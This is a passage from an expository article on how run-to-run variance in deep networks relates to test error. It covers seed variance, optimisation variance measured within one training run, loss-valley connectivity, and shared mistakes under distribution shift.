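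In one of Jordan's comparisons, variance also differed at the same test error. Removing data augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance of accuracy between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with fewer images. Averaging many networks raised accuracy to 91.2% without augmentation but only to 89.8% with fewer images, which suggests that the predictions also varied more without augmentation, so that variance made up more of the test error and bias less.

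Jordan varied only the random seed, so his result does not show how much accuracy depends on the training sample. The result also has exceptions. When he fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on the underlying distribution. For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21.

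Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that fine-tuned language models are often closer to the exceptions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that scores varied between fine-tuning runs by about twice the usual error bar for a limited test set. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training runs with different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For a model that solves 70% of such problems, the limited number of problems gives a standard error of only about 0.02, so the run that scored 0.311 was really worse. Pretraining looks more like Jordan's image classifiers. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the final loss hardly varied between seeds, yet averaging models that differed only in their initial weights, or only in data order, gave most of the benefit of ensembling, so models with similar losses were making different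 predictions.

### Measuring variance during a single run

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Variance*, looked for a substitute for training-set variance that needs only one network. They first studied double descent over time, in which test error falls, rises and falls again during training. To measure the variance, they trained five networks on random halves of a dataset after shuffling 20% of the labels. For error rates, the variance is the share of networks that disagree with the majority vote. The bias fell quickly and then stayed low and nearly constant, so later changes in test error came almost entirely from the variance, which followed the test error almost exactly, including small fluctuations.

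Their substitute replaces new training sets with new mini-batches. Starting from the current weights, they take one training step on a mini-batch $B$, record the network's class scores $f_B(x)$, return to the starting weights and repeat with other mini-batches. The *optimisation variance* is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_B\,\|f_B(x)-\bar f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}_B\,\|f_B(x)\|^2}$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average of the scores over mini-batches. Dividing by the size of the scores makes different stages of training comparable. They averaged the measure over 1,000 training inputs and used no test data.

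Training-set variance generally rose when test accuracy fell, including during sudden spikes in test error. Stopping training when the variance stopped falling gave test errors close to those from using the test set itself to decide when to stop. Across eight widths of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the variance had a correlation of −0.94 with test accuracy. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues found no strong correlation across architectures such as VGG and ResNet, a limitation the measure shares with sharpness.

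The definition suggests two further problems. Adding the same constant to every class's score changes the denominator but not the predictions. More seriously, a network that fits its training set almost perfectly has tiny gradients on every mini-batch, so one step hardly changes its weights. Its optimisation variance should be close to zero even if it has memorised random labels. The published tests used at most 20% label noise, so most of the labels were still informative.

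Two later substitutes, Kim and colleagues' local inconsistency and Arpit's test prediction variance (both 2026), use fresh inputs, so they can detect sensitivity that a perfect fit to the training data conceals. But the correlation of Arpit's measure with test error reverses when the training loss is high. Like sharpness, all three measures describe only the neighbourhood of one network, and training on a different set may produce a network outside it.

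There is evidence that a difference in training data is often enough to send two networks into separate valleys of the loss. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained pairs of networks on disjoint halves of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same initial weights and data order, and measured the loss along the straight line between the two trained sets of weights. With small batches, the loss rose partway along the line for every kind of network tested except those with one hidden layer.

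### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Variance is least reliable when the test data come from a different source than the training data, because networks can then make the same mistakes. Hepburn and colleagues call this *wrong agreement*, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same wrong answer. It determines how far disagreement falls short of error. Let $a$ be the wrong agreement and $o$ the share of inputs on which exactly one network is wrong. The average error of the two networks counts $a$ in full and $o$ by half, whereas disagreement counts $o$ in full and leaves out $a$. Inputs on which both are wrong in different ways count fully in both. Therefore

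$$\text{test error}-\text{disagreement}=a-\frac{o}{2}$$

Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs and tested them on cartoons. The error exceeded the disagreement between two separately trained networks by 46.2 percentage points, so both networks must have given the same wrong answer on at least 46.2% of the cartoons.

Hepburn and colleagues found that networks in the same valley of the loss surface make the same mistakes more often than networks in different valleys. Comparing two networks that started from the same weights is therefore a less sensitive way to detect errors than comparing two that started from different weights. Different initial weights do not help, however, if the training data lead every network to learn the same unsuitable rule.

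Yang and colleagues tested the networks from their main experiment on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Both bias and variance rose, but most of the additional error was bias. Someone tracking only variance would therefore have had some warning of the increase in error but would have underestimated its size.

Artificial corruption may also be an easy case. Yu and colleagues found that most of the methods they compared did well on corrupted images but generally failed on natural changes, such as a new camera location or a different style of picture. The agreement method in that comparison relies on a 2022 observation by Baek and colleagues, summarised in *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), that across many shifts, agreement between networks on the new data rises linearly with their agreement on familiar data. The method does not assume that disagreement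 equals error. Labelled examples from the familiar source can help convert agreement into an estimate of accuracy, as long as accuracy follows a similar line. When it does not, the error in the estimate cannot be detected from unlabelled data.

Networks that share mistakes can still differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several test distributions. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. He does not explain why, but one possibility is that mistakes on unfamiliar pictures come in groups. A network that relies slightly more on texture than another might then get many sketches wrong at once. This difference would not show up on the training images, because both networks would classify them equally well.
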